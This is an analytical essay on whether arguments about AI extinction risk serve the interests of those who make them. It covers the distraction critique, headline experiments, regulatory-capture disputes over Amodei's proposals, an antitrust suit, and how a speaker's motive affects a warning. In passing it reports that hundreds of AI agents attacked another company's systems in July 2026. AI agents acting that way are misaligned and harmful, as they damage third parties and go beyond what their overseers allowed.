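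*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accepts that long-term risks are real but argues that longtermist ethics suits AI companies. On this view, a company loses nothing by worrying about extinction, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Answering for discrimination or environmental damage, however, would cost it money now. The paper also objects that once a calculation includes almost endless future generations, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any violation of human rights today.

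This second objection is strong against calculations that count 100 trillion people. It is much weaker against the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about $1 billion a year, or one seven-thousandth of US federal spending. But Loi and colleagues are right that a count of deaths leaves out discrimination, surveillance and loss of dignity, so even the modest calculations can't be used to compare AI safety with much of AlgorithmWatch's work. Their claim that fear of extinction places no burden on companies looked weaker by late 2026, when that fear had led to proposals for governments to block the training of new models.

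Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer that debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

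Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of these steps. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that than talk of extinction. California's governor signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Frightening the public would also be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do little to prevent extinction.

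An employee of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, co-wrote the paper, so a reader who distrusts interested parties should check this analysis too. Much of the paper's evidence consists of examples from 2023 and 2024. The claim that executives dominate the debate has become more plausible since then. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another on 30 November 2026.

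Events have weakened the critics' position in another way. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, from December 2025, quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that AI is "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation. It adds that nobody had yet seen strategic misalignment, one of the feared risks. That claim became much harder to maintain after hundreds of AI agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026.

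### What people worry about after reading the headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them from the United States and the rest from Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the New York Times.

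Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
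| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes some chance findings likely, and their significance labels allow for this. The fall of 0.42 is what the distraction argument predicts, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. But the larger third experiment didn't replicate it. Participants in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

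This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but it can't show what years of such coverage would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A foundation's staff could stay as worried about biased algorithms and still give their next grant to AI safety. Whether that takes money from work on present harms depends on what the foundation would otherwise have funded. The donors in the 2022 forum debate were mostly choosing between AI safety and malaria nets.

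### Rules that only large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to suit themselves instead of the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned earlier accusations of regulatory capture and called for slower AI development. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the July incident had shown how a group of agents could misbehave. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

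Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments and independent audits, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases.

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called this "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones can't. For example, if complying costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend all of its revenue.

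A law can avoid this problem by covering only the most powerful models, but then a lot depends on the threshold. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually.

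He has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost about $1.6 million in ten years. Congress could raise the threshold over time. But exempting small models has a drawback, since safety advocates also worry about models that anyone can download and modify to remove most safeguards.

Whether Amodei's plan favours Anthropic depends on the policy measure. If every company has to wait 60 to 90 days, the leader keeps its lead, whereas a leader that waited alone would lose 60 to 90 days of it. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that coordination would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cap on how capable AI may become would be worse for the leader, because the leader would reach the cap first and its rivals could then catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman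 and Greg Brockman proposed limits of roughly this kind on the same day as Amodei's second essay, though a company could exceed each limit by proving that its safeguards worked.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and argues that such monitoring works only when a government enforces it.

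Sacks and Karpf therefore agree that the plan serves Anthropic, but Sacks opposes an approval system and Karpf wants tougher government enforcement. Like Karpf, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Legislators who distrust the companies have a reason to let someone else write the rules, but they must decide on other grounds how strict the rules should be.

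### The antitrust suit and the companies' answers

Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the four companies on 18 September. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. They say that an agreement to improve AI more slowly makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

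Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or a law. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said he would never agree to an exemption because the companies could use it to collude. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel". Sacks thought market pressure and liability for harmful products already gave them reason to be careful.

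This leaves a sincerely worried company with few options. If it slows down alone, it may lose customers to its rivals, and if it agrees with them to slow down, it may face a lawsuit. If it asks for a law that binds everyone, critics accuse it of regulatory capture. So a company's request for regulation is weak evidence of a selfish motive, because a worried company would probably do the same.

Trump's objection also fits badly with Sacks's. Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can't both help the leading companies and ruin them, though weak rules might do the first and strict rules the second.

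In his defence, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes some of the company's voluntary steps, and VandeHei and Allen report that it recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic lost through these delays, or whether it also had technical reasons for them. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply. By 2 December, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law.

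People who want AI to develop quickly have interests too. Investors in start-ups gain from lighter regulation, and subscribers want better products soon. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who called fears of AI unfalsifiable, run an AI company. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, and that Nick Clegg, then at Meta, wanted the debate to focus on current problems. Anthropic also profits from speed, since its value to investors depends on how much it can sell.

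### Two arguments for the same cause

The suspicion that advocates choose arguments for their persuasiveness is harder to dismiss, because they have been open about doing so. Nanda wanted to leave moral philosophy out of introductions to effective altruism, and Shulman and Thornley advised longtermists to use cost-benefit analysis when they talk to governments.

That isn't dishonest if the advocates also think the argument is sound. A doctor whose main worry is cancer may tell a teenager that smoking stains the teeth, which is true and may work better. But avoiding stained teeth justifies much less effort than avoiding cancer, so the teenager may not try very hard to quit. Similarly, the interests of living people may justify less spending on AI safety, or a shorter delay, than the advocate wants.

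A more serious worry is that wanting a second argument makes people less careful about checking whether it works. Gregory Lewis, who estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing existential risk, explains the problem in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she is more interested in human welfare, and Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. It would be surprising if one choice were best for two such different purposes, so Eleanor has reason to suspect that Oliver likes opera and went looking for another argument for it.

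Lewis accepts that causes that serve one purpose well often serve another fairly well. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the fastest runner is seldom the best thrower. If 20 causes were ranked for each purpose and the two rankings were unrelated, the same cause would top both only one time in 20.

AI safety is a less surprising case than opera because both calculations multiply the same fall in the probability of extinction by a number of people, and only that number differs. Among projects to prevent extinction, the one that reduces the probability most per dollar is therefore the best on both calculations. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, a dollar spent on AI safety saves about 3.6 million times as many lives as a dollar spent finding asteroids, whether 8.2 billion people are at stake or 100 trillion.

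Malaria nets do almost nothing to prevent extinction, so how AI safety compares with them depends on how many people count. If only living people count, several published estimates, by Greaves and MacAskill, Thornley and Lewis, favour the health charities. This is some evidence against the charge that these writers set out to make AI safety win whether or not future people count.

Some calculations favour AI safety for the sake of living people, such as the one in the forum post of August 2022 and the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Both came up in arguments about whether longtermism was necessary, where Lewis's warning gives reason to look for bias. Two examples are only weak evidence of it, however.

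The two counts also imply different delays. For the same case, Bostrom's simplest model implies waiting about nine years, while the longtermist version implies waiting 40.

Justifying a government budget for AI safety doesn't require much of a coincidence, because the work only has to be worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley argue, more surprisingly, that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. This claim deserves extra checking because it would be convenient for anyone who wants longtermists and supporters of cost-benefit analysis to back the same programme, and because Shulman and Thornley support it only with an invented example.

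Lewis's warning applies to Anthropic as well. Amodei argues that a company can best encourage others to adopt safe practices when it leads the industry, which makes commercial success good for safety. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy. One way to check is to find out whether rivals adopted particular safety practices because Anthropic had, and whether that outweighed the extra speed.

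### What a motive can show

A speaker's motives matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Suppose also that the head of the company that built it would warn the public 80% of the time if it were dangerous, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings also bring publicity. The warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 13%. If an independent scientist would give the same warning 80% of the time if the system were dangerous but only 10% of the time if it weren't, the scientist's warning should raise the estimate to 47%.

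A warning is therefore better evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it. Swoboda and colleagues mention Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that he was leaving Google mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". If Sacks was right, that resignation should persuade people less than Hinton's, but the orchestration wouldn't show that the models were safe.

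Anyone can check the multiplication behind the case for AI safety without having to trust whoever first did it. But the result depends on estimates of how high the risk is and how much of it safety work removes, and those often come from people who work on AI safety or hope to attract money to it.

The forecasting tournament provides a partial check on the first estimate, because its superforecasters had far fewer ties to effective altruism than its experts did. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, saving a living person costs about $410 at the experts' risk estimate of 3% and $3,200 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both are less than the $5,000 it costs the best health charities to save a life. Even at the superforecasters' estimate, the benefits of a $10 billion government budget would be worth about three times its cost on Shulman and Thornley's cautious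 assumptions, provided that each further billion reduced the risk by as much as the first.

The estimate of how much of the risk the money removes has no similar check. If $1 billion removes only 0.1% of the risk, the cost per life on the superforecasters' figure rises to $32,000, and the government budget returns about a third of what it costs. Both conclusions therefore depend on an estimate that Greaves and MacAskill describe as their own judgement. A donor or finance ministry worried about bias would learn more by asking outsiders to estimate what safety research achieves than by arguing about motives.
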